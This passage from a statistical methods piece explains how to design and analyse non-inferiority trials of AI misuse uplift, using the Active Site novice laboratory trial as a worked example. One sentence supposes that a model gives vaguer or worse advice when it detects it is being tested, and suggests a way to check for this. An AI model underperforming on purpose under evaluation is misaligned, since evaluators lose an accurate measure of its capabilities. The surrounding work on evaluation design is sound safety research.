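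Researchers also assume a different true uplift for each goal. To plan for detection, they assume that the model gives the dangerous amount of uplift and calculate the chance of detecting it. To plan for exclusion, they assume that it gives little or none and calculate the chance of showing that. *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes the two calculations as symmetrical. The formulas are identical for average scores but can differ a lot when successes are rare.

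With a base rate of 6.6% and 95% power, the ratio formula gives 68 people per arm to detect a fivefold uplift and 119 to rule one out. Detection takes fewer people because researchers expect a third of the AI arm to succeed, which makes the ratio easier to estimate. If the model adds nothing, both arms have only a few successes and the estimate is much less precise. A trial with 68 people per arm would still pass a model with no uplift about 80% of the time at a margin of 5, but would have little chance of doing so at a margin of 2.

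### Ways to need fewer people

**Graded scores.** A score gives more information per person than a yes-or-no outcome. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the margin is 10, about 70 people per arm are enough, compared with 505 for a ratio of 2 on complete successes. But the researchers have to defend a margin on a scale that nobody uses outside the study. An average can also hide a dangerous uplift in a few people. If a model raised 5% of participants from 40 points to 100 and did nothing for the rest, the average uplift would be only 3 points and the model would probably pass.

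**Milestones.** The earlier example task has five independent steps, and novices complete each one half the time. With the margin set at a ratio of 2 for the whole task, a trial that counts only complete successes needs 1,106 people per arm. If everyone attempts every step, the analyst can instead estimate the risk ratio for each step and multiply the five together, which takes only 179 people per arm. The saving shrinks if the same people tend to succeed at every step. The calculation fails if people must finish one step before they can try the next, as in some tasks in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues also found that their milestones came too late in each task to separate people who had made real progress from people who had barely started.

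**Adjustment for baseline skill.** Researchers can test participants' ability before the trial and then remove the part of each result that this ability predicts. If baseline ability and trial scores had a correlation of 0.5, adjustment would cut the sample by a quarter (0.5²). Real savings are usually smaller. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, re-analysed 50 medical trials and found that adjustment typically cut the variance by 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. A 4.6% cut would reduce a trial of 505 per arm to 482. Adjustment takes little extra work, but researchers have to choose the variables in advance. Uplift researchers don't yet know which to choose, though nonverbal reasoning predicted success at one task in the internet-only arm of the Active Site trial.

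*Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) describes a newer version, in which a model uses baseline data to predict how each person would do in the control arm, and the analyst adjusts for that prediction. Building such a model requires data from similar trials, and few uplift trials exist.

When participants serve as their own controls, each doing one task with the model and a similar task without it, differences in ability largely cancel out. With a standard deviation of 20, a margin of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores, about 35 people could replace the 140 needed in a two-arm trial. Vaccaro and colleagues list a cybersecurity study by Meta in which 62 volunteers worked under both conditions.

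The drawback is that people who use the model first will remember what they learned and do better on the later task without it, which makes uplift look smaller and false reassurance more likely. If everyone uses the model second, practice makes uplift look larger, an error that is safer for the public but unfair to the developer. The design suits short tasks on unrelated topics but would work badly for eight weeks of laboratory training.

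Collecting many answers from each person, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists, is a weaker substitute for recruiting more people. Suppose each person works in only one arm and answers 100 questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 answers from ten people would then carry about as much information as 92 independent answers.

**Interim looks.** Researchers can analyse the results partway through and stop early if the upper bound on uplift is already below the margin. Each look adds a chance of wrongly passing the model. Testing at 5% halfway through and again at the end raises the total risk to about 8%, so each look needs a stricter threshold. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* shows how to set these thresholds for a non-inferiority trial of plasma donation. Stopping because uplift already looks dangerous needs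 no correction, since it can't wrongly pass the model. Interim looks don't reduce the number of participants if everyone starts at the same time, as in the Active Site trial, so researchers would have to recruit in waves.

Researchers could also check the data partway through a trial and add participants if the base rate turns out to be low. The FDA suggests checking the overall event rate without revealing the rate in each arm. In its newer draft, the European agency warns that even this can substantially raise the risk of wrongly concluding non-inferiority, and it advises against doing so without special statistical methods. The newer advice seems safer for misuse trials.

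Several laboratories can run the same protocol, each with its own randomly assigned arms, and combine their results. This spreads out the recruiting but doesn't reduce the total number of participants needed, and may increase it. Four laboratories with 127 people per arm would together have 90% power to exclude a ratio of 2 if the true ratio were 1 in all of them. If the true ratio typically varied between laboratories by a factor of about 1.35, power would fall to about 80%, and further still because four laboratories are too few to measure that variation well. But pooling would make the result depend less on one city's students or one team's way of running the experiment. Even if the pooled result passes, the report should give each laboratory's own estimate, because an average could hide one site where the model helped a great deal.

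## Making sure the trial could have detected uplift

A large trial can still make a dangerous model look safe if the two arms end up more alike than they should be. Suppose some people in the internet-only arm secretly use a chatbot and some in the AI arm ignore theirs. This lowers both the measured uplift and its upper bound, so the trial supports a claim of no meaningful uplift that may be false. Recruiting more people makes this worse, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval around an estimate that is too low.

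A trial has assay sensitivity if it can detect an effect of the relevant size when one exists. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains why this matters more in a non-inferiority trial. Without assay sensitivity, a superiority trial makes a good drug look useless, while a non-inferiority trial can make a useless drug look as good as an effective one. Finding a difference shows that a trial could detect one, but a successful non-inferiority trial provides no such evidence.

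The guidance also covers a case very similar to showing no misuse uplift, in which a company tries to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect by finding that it is equally common in patients on the drug and on a placebo. The FDA says such a trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect, because otherwise nobody knows whether the trial would have detected it.

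### Noise and bias

Random noise makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass because it widens the confidence interval, but anything that makes the arms' results more alike lowers the estimated uplift and makes the test easier to pass. The table uses the invented trial of graded scores, with 50 people per arm, a standard deviation of 20 and a margin of 10 points.

| Invented trial | Chance that a model with a true uplift of 10 points passes | Chance that a harmless model passes |
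|---|---|---|
| Runs as planned | 5% | 80% |
| Noisier scores (standard deviation of 30) | 5% | 50% |
| 40% of the AI arm never use the model | 26% | 80% |
| 40% of the AI arm never use it and 20% of the internet-only arm secretly do | 44% | 80% |

Noise makes a harmless model less likely to pass the trial but leaves the risk of false reassurance at 5%. In the last row, that risk is almost nine times as high as planned, and with 400 people per arm it would be above 99%.

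The FDA guidance notes that sponsors of non-inferiority trials have a strong incentive to reduce noise but a much weaker one to prevent errors that shrink the difference between groups. An AI developer would likewise benefit from precise scoring but has little to gain from teaching participants to use its model well.

Random mistakes can also make a difference look smaller than it is. If scorers mislabel 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, a true difference of 30 percentage points shrinks to 24. The European Medicines Agency warns that even unsystematic flaws can bias the estimate toward no difference, and that doubtful assay sensitivity may make a non-inferiority comparison impossible to interpret.

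### How a trial can hide uplift

| Problem | Effect on measured uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only participants use AI | Smaller | The baseline rises |
| The AI arm uses the model little or badly | Smaller | Participants miss help the model could give |
| The model refuses | Smaller | Safeguards hide what the model knows |
| Tasks are too hard | Smaller difference, very uncertain ratio | Almost everyone fails |
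| Tasks are too easy | Smaller | Almost everyone succeeds |
| Participants drop out | Smaller if dropout is even, either way if it is uneven | People who leave can't benefit, and they may differ between arms |
| The trial is short | Either way | People may still be learning to use the model, or the model may mainly save time |
| The model performs worse when it detects a test | Smaller | Participants get worse help than an attacker would |

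A simple formula shows how under-use and contamination combine. If a share a of the AI arm uses the model, a share c of the internet-only arm also gets AI help, and the model adds U points for anyone who uses it, then

measured uplift = (a − c) × U.

If 60% of the AI arm and 20% of the controls use the model, a true uplift of 10 points appears as 4. Measured ratios shrink too. If a model multiplies success by five, and 60% of the AI arm and 10% of the controls use it, the measured ratio is (1 + 0.6 × 4)/(1 + 0.1 × 4), or about 2.4, which is below the 2.8 that Anthropic has used as a threshold.

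Contamination was probably small in the Active Site trial. The four controls who admitted using AI said they did so in no more than a quarter of sessions, and when Hong and colleagues excluded them, no conclusion changed.

A more serious possibility is that participants used the models too little. Over the eight weeks, their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so heavier use might not have changed much. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory technique better by watching. If so, that would be a limit of the models rather than a flaw in the trial.

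Task difficulty is harder to judge. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the organisers deliberately made the conditions very challenging for novices, and that the result gives them some confidence that there was no large effect. A difficult task leaves room for a model to help, but a task can be too difficult to show any difference. If nobody in either arm of 40 people succeeds, the upper bound on the AI arm's success rate is 7.2%, so the trial passes with a margin of 10 percentage points even though it provides no information about how the model compares with the internet. A ratio margin is safer here, because with no successes the ratio is undefined and the trial can't pass.

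Dropout in the same trial was nearly even, with 13 people in the AI arm and 12 in the internet-only arm leaving early or missing too many sessions. Uneven dropout is more dangerous because, if the weakest controls give up in frustration and the analysis ignores them, the control arm looks better and uplift looks smaller.

A trial can miss uplift if it is too long or too short. The AI arm finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average, so a shorter trial might have shown more uplift on that task. For harder tasks, eight weeks may have been too little time for participants to turn the models' help into a finished product.

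A model might also give vaguer or worse advice if it detects that it is being tested, and dozens of novices asking near-identical questions would be a strong clue. Removing refusals doesn't solve this, since a model can answer badly without refusing. To check for this, researchers can put questions from the participants' conversations to the same model in unrelated settings and ask specialists to compare the answers.

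### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Some readers took the Active Site trial's null result as proof that novices lack hands-on skills that no chatbot can teach. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, tested that explanation on one step of one laboratory task. Participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and the right way to combine them. Anyone could work this out on a computer, so a model should have been able to help.

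In the original study, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 were recorded as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct. The researchers therefore used participants' laboratory notebooks to recode the step by what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination, including the four the original study had already marked wrong, and another four had used the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, which raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

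The 41% may overstate novices' skill, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway. The recoded figures cover only the AI arm, so they don't change the estimate of uplift, but they weaken the claim that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

The reanalysis found that the mid-2025 models made several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that they handled poorly written prompts much worse. These findings have different implications for assay sensitivity. If a model gives wrong advice however people ask, low uplift is a correct result for that model, although it is weak evidence about its successors. If the model would have given correct advice to a better prompt, the trial underestimated what a more practised user could do with it. The trial had no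 arm that could separate these explanations from a third, that the tasks were too hard to learn in eight weeks whatever help participants had.

### Positive controls

A positive control is an extra arm whose participants get help known to work. If that arm does no better than the internet-only arm, the trial was too insensitive to show that any model gives no meaningful uplift.

Studies of whether drugs lengthen the QT interval, the stretch of the heartbeat mentioned earlier, routinely include a positive control. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*, the international guidelines require one and expect the study to be able to detect an average lengthening of about 5 milliseconds. Researchers usually choose moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that typically lengthens the interval by 10 milliseconds or more. According to another Applied Clinical Trials article, the control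 is meant to show that the study can detect a change at the threshold of regulatory concern.

If an uplift trial's positive control is a full-time tutor who adds 30 points, detecting that effect doesn't show that the trial could detect an effect as small as a 10-point margin. A better control would be help whose effect is close to the margin, such as a tutor available for an hour a week, but this requires a larger tutor arm. With 50 people in the internet-only arm and a standard deviation of 20 points, a 90% chance of detecting a 30-point effect requires fewer than ten people in the tutor arm, while the same chance of detecting a 10-point effect requires about 110.

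Three kinds of help could serve as the control:

| Positive control | What it checks | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A human tutor | Whether novices can learn the tasks in the time allowed | Says nothing about whether people can use the model |
| Tested written instructions | Whether good information alone is enough | Someone has to write instructions that novices can follow |
| A stronger AI model | Whether participants can get help from a chatbot | Its uplift may be unknown, and the newest model has no stronger rival |

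A human tutor is probably the best positive control for a laboratory trial, because if a tutor doesn't help novices, the tasks or the time allowed were unsuitable. But a tutor can watch novices work and correct their technique, so a trial could detect a tutor's help and still miss a chatbot's. Researchers could address this by giving the AI arm a short extra task on which earlier trials found clear uplift. If the AI arm gains nothing on that task, its members probably don't know how to use the model.

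Moxifloxacin has a well-documented effect, but no tutor does, so if the tutor arm of an uplift trial did badly, the tutor might just be a poor teacher. A pilot study could reduce this doubt and also estimate the tutor's effect, which sets the upper limit on the margin.

Adding an arm to a trial costs less than it might seem. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti writes in a post for METR that most of the costs are fixed and that, once participants are recruited, adding another AI model for them to use is straightforward. A tutor arm needs more labour. If five tutors each coached five people through all 39 four-hour sessions, they would work 780 hours in total. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $78,000, or 4% of the trial's cost. The participants' pay and bench space would add to that.

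The ethical objection to a positive control is stronger, because the control deliberately gives some participants skills they could misuse. The internet-only arm loses nothing, unlike patients on a placebo in a drug trial, who may miss a treatment they need. Teaching these skills is tolerable when the proxy tasks are harmless and the tutor covers only standard undergraduate material. It is much harder to defend when the task is to write an attack plan, because the tutor would be coaching people to plan a weapon. Researchers could instead run the positive control on a harmless project of similar difficulty, though that would test the trial's method more than its ability to detect uplift in attack planning.

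Drug companies can sometimes skip the positive control by showing that trials of the same design have reliably detected the side effect before. This is difficult for uplift trials, because few exist, and the models and people's skill with them change from one trial to the next.

### Helpful-only models, training and incentives

A developer that wants to measure what its model can do should test a helpful-only version, with the refusals removed. The models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, but that doesn't by itself remove refusals trained into the model. Refusals can also change during a study. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had begun to see many more refusals from what was supposed to be the same model. Even if the public will never get the helpful-only version, the developer can make a separate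 claim about its safeguards. If one trial tests capability and safeguards together, readers can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or refused to share it.

Participants also need to know how to use the model. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of general training before randomisation, with no examples from the study's tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest future studies train people more intensively and more often. One expert in the interviews thought a complete novice would show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning about AI.

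Another expert distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they would do if the model were released and they then had years to improve. People often confuse the two, and a safety claim usually depends on the second. Righetti adds that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Training participants can't reproduce all of this, but it brings them closer to a determined attacker, who has time to practise. The organisers can also pay participants for success as well as attendance, which gives them a financial reason to follow useful advice.

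### Usage logs and contamination

Researchers who log every search and conversation can estimate a and c in the formula instead of assuming them. If they expect 80% of the AI arm to use the model and 5% of the controls to use AI, they can multiply the margin by 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05) in advance. A margin of 10 points becomes 7.5 points, and the trial needs about 1.8 times as many people.

Logs cover only the devices that the researchers control. The Active Site researchers told participants not to study the tasks at home, but could not monitor them there. The experts in the interviews therefore suggest supplementing monitoring with incentives to comply and an "amnesty" period after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that the unit of randomisation should match the way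 people influence one another. For example, if participants work in teams or classes, the organisers can assign each whole group to one arm, so that a member with a chatbot can't help another without one.

Some of the experts would remove rule-breakers from the study or exclude their data. That is risky after randomisation, because people who cheat are unlikely to be typical. The most determined control participants may be the most likely to look for a chatbot, and removing them would leave a weaker baseline.

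### Which participants to analyse

In an analysis as assigned, also called intention-to-treat, researchers compare participants by the arm they were assigned to, whatever they actually did. This keeps the balance that randomisation created. People who don't follow their assignment shrink the difference between arms. That makes the analysis cautious in a superiority trial, where a benefit becomes harder to claim, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes the safety claim easier to support. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* notes that the effect of being assigned a treatment differs from the effect of receiving it unless almost everyone complies. An attacker who wants a model's help will use it, so the effect of use is the one that matters for misuse.

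The traditional alternative is a per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed the rules. Hong and colleagues report both. On the cell-growing task, the AI arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than the internet-only arm's in the analysis as assigned, and 17.2 points higher among the 128 people who met the attendance rules. The usual approximation gives one-sided 95% upper bounds of about 26 and 30 points. The per-protocol difference was statistically significant, which is some evidence that the trial could detect uplift on this task, but not that it could on the harder ones.

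The rules for that analysis measured attendance much more than use of AI. A participant needed only one recorded interaction to count as engaged, and a web search qualified, so someone in the AI arm could have attended every session without asking a model anything and still been included.

A stricter rule that excluded non-users would introduce its own bias. If the most able people in the AI arm finished the work without the model, excluding them would lower that arm's average and hide uplift. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency advises against using per-protocol analyses by default, even in non-inferiority trials, but it also advises against simply analysing patients as assigned when they switch to the other arm's treatment.

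One way to address both points is to keep everyone in the analysis and divide the measured uplift by (a − c), the difference in use between the arms. In the invented trial, the uplift was 3 points with an upper bound of 9.6. Suppose that, according to the logs, 60% of the AI arm used the model and no controls did. The estimated uplift among users is then 3/0.6 = 5 points, with an upper bound of about 16. With a margin of 10 points, the trial passes when participants are analysed as assigned but fails for those who used the model. This calculation assumes that assignment to the AI arm affects results only through use of the model. It also treats use as yes or no, although real use varies widely, so the researchers have to define a "user" before they see the results. The cautious choice is to report both analyses and base the claim on the less reassuring one.

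The agency also warns against filling in missing results in both arms from the same distribution, because this makes the arms look more similar.

### Preregistration

The European Medicines Agency expects the trial protocol to say in advance how researchers will assess assay sensitivity. For an uplift trial, that means specifying the positive control, the result that would count as detecting its effect, the minimum acceptable use of the model in the treatment group, the maximum acceptable AI use among controls, and the main analysis. Without such rules, a developer can explain away a failed positive control after a reassuring result. Researchers should also use the same model version throughout the trial. The Active Site trial added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, which suited a study of frontier models in general but would make a claim about a single model harder to interpret.

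Some mid-trial changes are safe if the people making them can't see which arm is doing better. On the trial's second day, Hong and colleagues eased the entry requirement for later tasks after few people had met it. They also lowered the success threshold for another task before anyone had unblinded the data.

Righetti also recommends preregistering predictions. If experts predict how many novices will succeed with each kind of help, a very low success rate in every arm is an early sign that the tasks were too hard.

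The agency says that converting a superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial after it has started is rarely acceptable. The organisers may choose the margin to fit the data, and they may not have guarded against lapses, such as poor adherence, that do more damage in a non-inferiority trial.

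## Worked example with rare successes: the 2025 Active Site laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial without a margin, so it cannot now become a proper non-inferiority trial, but we can still calculate how much uplift its results rule out. That amount depends on the task, the scale and even the formula, because only nine of the 153 participants achieved the primary outcome.

### What the researchers expected

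Participants received objectives for five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They had an equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Active Site chose this outcome because anyone who fails one of the three can't make a virus from scratch.

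To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers simulated success rates for each core task.

| Core task | Expected, internet-only / AI arm | Observed, internet-only / AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% / 58% | 55.3% / 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18.4% / 15.6% |
| Producing the virus | 42% / 63% | 11.8% / 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% |

The trial needed about 75 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. The researchers expected the models to help most with assembling DNA and least with growing cells, but the results were the opposite.

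Outside forecasters also predicted too many successes. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only arm and 27% for the AI arm. By the same sample size formula, detecting that difference would have taken about 115 people per arm, so the trial would have been too small even if the forecasts had been right. Superforecasters were closest to the results, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

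### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm and five of the 76 in the internet-only arm completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the one-sided p-value is 0.759.

The internet-only arm had five successes, so the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, a success rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, at the observed base rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

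The researchers had preregistered a z-test, which relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable when successes are rare. When they saw how few people were succeeding, but before they knew which arm anyone was in, they switched to Fisher's exact test. A non-inferiority analysis faces the same problem, because the usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the same approximation.

### Interval methods for small counts

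Three families of methods can produce the one-sided 95% upper bound that a non-inferiority test needs.

**The normal approximation**, also called the Wald method, treats the observed success rates as if they were the true ones. The observed difference is −1.4 percentage points and its standard error is

SE = √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) = 3.8 points,

so the upper bound is −1.4 + 1.645 × 3.8, or 4.9 points. The method's weakness is clearest when nobody succeeds. The standard error is then zero, and the formula reports with complete certainty that the model gives no uplift.

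**Score methods** ask which true rates could plausibly have produced the data, and they calculate the spread separately for each candidate rate. For a single arm, Wilson's version keeps every rate p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n,

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.645 here. This gives a range of 2.4% to 11.1% for the AI arm and 3.2% to 12.9% for the internet-only arm. Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues used for differences, combines the two ranges. Uplift would be larger than it looks if the AI arm's true rate were above the observed 5.2% or the internet-only arm's were below 6.6%. The AI arm's range extends 5.9 points upward and the internet-only arm's extends 3.3 points downward. The upper bound is therefore

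−1.4 + √(5.9² + 3.3²) = 5.4 points.

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* sets out the same "square-and-add" procedure for a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

**Exact methods** add up the probabilities of the possible outcomes instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Applying Fisher's test to a range of odds ratios gives the largest one that the test doesn't reject. For this trial it is 3.0, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.7 at a base rate of 6.6%.

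| Method | Upper bound on the difference | Upper bound on the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.9 points | 2.3 |
| Score | 5.4 points | 2.2 |
| Exact (Fisher's test in reverse) | Not applicable | About 2.7 |

For the ratio, the normal approximation works with logarithms, and the score method is Koopman's, which Hong and colleagues also used.

Statisticians mostly advise against the normal approximation when successes are rare. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* advises against it for very small failure rates and recommends Wilson's method, or an exact method when the count is zero. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* says the approximation performs poorly even in large samples. For ratios, *Compbdt*, a paper on a program for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 methods in which a score-type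 method did best. However, *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* describes earlier studies that reached different conclusions, including one in which the normal approximation was very cautious with 50 people per arm.

The choice of method usually matters only in close cases. When *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated the results of antibiotic trials, 170 of 216 comparisons showed non-inferiority by the normal approximation and 165 by Newcombe's method. The Active Site trial is a close case if the margin is 5 points, because it passes by the normal approximation (p = 0.047) and narrowly fails by a score method (p = 0.06). The protocol should name the method in advance so that a developer can't later choose whichever one gives the result it wants.

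### Small differences and large ratios

Whichever formula the analyst uses, the trial rules out an uplift of about 5 or 6 percentage points on the primary outcome but does not rule out a doubling. Both can hold because the true base rate may well be lower than the observed 6.6%, in which case a doubling would add fewer than 6.6 points. If the true rates were 4% in the internet-only arm and 8% in the AI arm, the success rate would double but rise by only 4 points. The expected counts would then be about three successes and six, and the observed five and four would not be very surprising.

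The trial's designers planned to detect a gain of 21.6 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.15. The data easily rule out a gain that large in percentage points, but they don't rule out the ratio, which is just below the upper bound of 2.2.

These bounds also depend on the outcomes of very few people. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, the upper bounds would have been 8.6 percentage points for the difference and 3.0 for the ratio.

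Novices succeeded much more often at growing cells, and the results on the two scales are reversed. In the AI arm, 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet-only arm. The upper bounds are 26 points for the difference and 1.5 for the ratio, so the data exclude a doubling but not an uplift of 15 points. Excluding a doubling means very little here, because the ratio would be only 1.8 even if every novice in the AI arm had succeeded.

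The table gives the upper bounds for every task, using Newcombe's method for differences and Koopman's for ratios.

| Outcome | Observed difference | Upper bound | Observed ratio | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 5.4 points | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Handling liquids | 4.2 points | 14.8 points | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Growing cells | 13.6 points | 25.9 points | 1.25 | 1.5 |
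| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 7.2 points | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Producing the virus | 6.3 points | 15.9 points | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 points | 11.7 points | 1.58 | 3.8 |

A developer who wanted to claim that uplift was below 10 percentage points on each of the five tasks would fail on four of them. With a ratio margin of 2, the claim would fail on producing the virus and measuring RNA, which had few successes.

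All these bounds count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who met the attendance rules, the upper bound on the primary outcome is 6.4 points instead of 5.4. Using the stricter one-sided 2.5% level that drug regulators use has a larger effect, raising the bounds for all participants to 6.9 points and a ratio of 2.6.

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". On the primary outcome, the data support this claim only if a doubling doesn't count as substantial.

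### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues tried to get more information from so few successes by analysing all five tasks together after seeing the results. Their Bayesian model gives each participant a skill level, so success at one task predicts better performance on the others. It also estimates a separate effect of AI access for each task but pulls these estimates toward one another, which statisticians call partial pooling. This pull is strongest for tasks with few successes.

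The researchers calculated two risk ratios from the fitted model. The estimate for completing the three core tasks was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate for a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, attempted by new participants, was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a 78% probability that AI access helps at all with the core tasks, and an 86% probability that it helps with the hypothetical new task.

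They conclude that the data exclude effects above about 2.6-fold. In a Bayesian analysis, this means such effects have a probability of roughly 2.5%. Smaller but still serious effects are more probable. If the posterior distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures, there is about a 13% chance that the ratio for a typical task is above 2, and about a 7% chance for the core tasks. At a 5% threshold, then, the pooled analysis doesn't exclude a doubling either.

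The figure 2.62 appears twice in the paper by coincidence, and the two uses are easy to confuse:

- In the primary analysis, 2.62 is the top of the confidence interval for completing all three core tasks, based only on the nine people who did so.
- In the pooled analysis, 2.62 is the top of the credible interval for success on one typical task, based on all five tasks and the model's assumptions.

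Active Site's summary for general readers gives a third range, 0.69 to 2.4, which matches the pooled estimate for the core tasks. Anyone who quotes an upper limit from this trial should name the outcome and analysis it comes from.

Hong and colleagues compared four models by how well each predicted data it had not seen, using a score on which higher is better. Allowing for participants' skill raised the score substantially, from −362.7 to −309.0. Pooling the effects across tasks made little difference, since the best model without pooling scored −310.8. So there is little evidence that the five tasks are similar enough to share information, and five tasks are too few to show how much the effect of AI varies between them. The researchers report that their other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different results for individual tasks.

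### Can an average stand for end-to-end success?

An attacker must complete the whole sequence of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the gains multiply, so a ratio of 1.42 on each of three tasks would become 2.9 for completing all three. A limit of 2.6 per task would allow a far larger effect on the sequence.

The tasks in this trial were not independent, though. If they had been, about one person in the internet-only arm and one or two in the AI arm would have completed all three, given the success rates on each task. Five people in the internet-only arm and four in the AI arm did. Much of the success was probably concentrated among a few capable people, and participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. When the same people succeed at everything, the ratio for the sequence is close to the ratio for its hardest task, so multiplying the separate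 ratios would be misleading.

An average across tasks can also understate a gain in completing the whole sequence. If a model tripled success on the hardest task and did nothing on the other four, the average ratio (the fifth root of 3) would be only about 1.25, but end-to-end success could triple. This is realistic because the 2025 models gave little help with assembling DNA, and Rodriguez and colleagues found 2026 models more accurate at that task. Such an improvement would barely raise an average that includes a warm-up task on which about 80% of both arms succeeded.

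Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can raise the counts for several steps. When the researchers modelled how far each person got on each task, the probability that AI access helped ranged from 81% to 96%. This is reasonable evidence that the AI models gave some help, but it doesn't show how much they raised the chance of finishing, which is what a margin for end-to-end success limits.

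### Why a margin chosen now is post hoc

The trial's results are public, so anyone proposing a margin today can see whether the trial would meet it. The table applies five plausible margins to two outcomes at the one-sided 5% level.

| Margin | Where the number comes from | All three core tasks | Growing cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | A round number | Depends on the formula | Fails |
| 15 points | An example of larger uplift in Righetti's post for METR | Passes | Fails |
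| Ratio of 2 | Anthropic's threshold for experts' written protocols | Fails | Passes |
| Ratio of 2.8 | Anthropic's threshold for novices' written plans | Passes | Passes |
| Ratio of 5 | An example given by Vaccaro and colleagues | Passes | Passes |

A developer and a critic could both choose a 15-point margin, but the developer could apply it to the core tasks and the critic to growing cells. Both could defend their choices, but the 5% limit on false reassurance would not apply to either one.

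Anthropic published its ratio of 2.8 in May 2025, a month before the trial began, so it wasn't chosen after seeing the results. But Anthropic set it for scores on written plans, and anyone applying it to laboratory work would be choosing to do so with the results known. Even with a margin of 2.8, whether the trial shows non-inferiority at the stricter 2.5% level depends on the formula. The upper bound is 2.6 by Koopman's method, which is below the margin, and 2.83 by the normal approximation, which is just above it.

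The fivefold margin is the easiest to connect to actual risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet-only arm succeeded. Under that assumption, the median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The 2025 trial rules out a ratio of 5 (p = 0.002 by the normal approximation), which supports Active Site's statement that there was probably no large effect. Given the forecast, however, a government might not tolerate even an uplift just below fivefold.

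Setting a margin in advance would not have solved every problem, because the relative increase that a fixed margin allows depends on the base rate. At the base rate the researchers expected, a preregistered margin of 10 points would have allowed the AI arm to reach 28.8%, about one and a half times the internet-only rate. At the lower base rate they observed, the same margin would have allowed two and a half times the internet-only rate, and the trial would have passed. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* warns that a trial can pass with a fixed difference margin while a very large relative increase is still plausible. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* shows the same effect with odds ratios.

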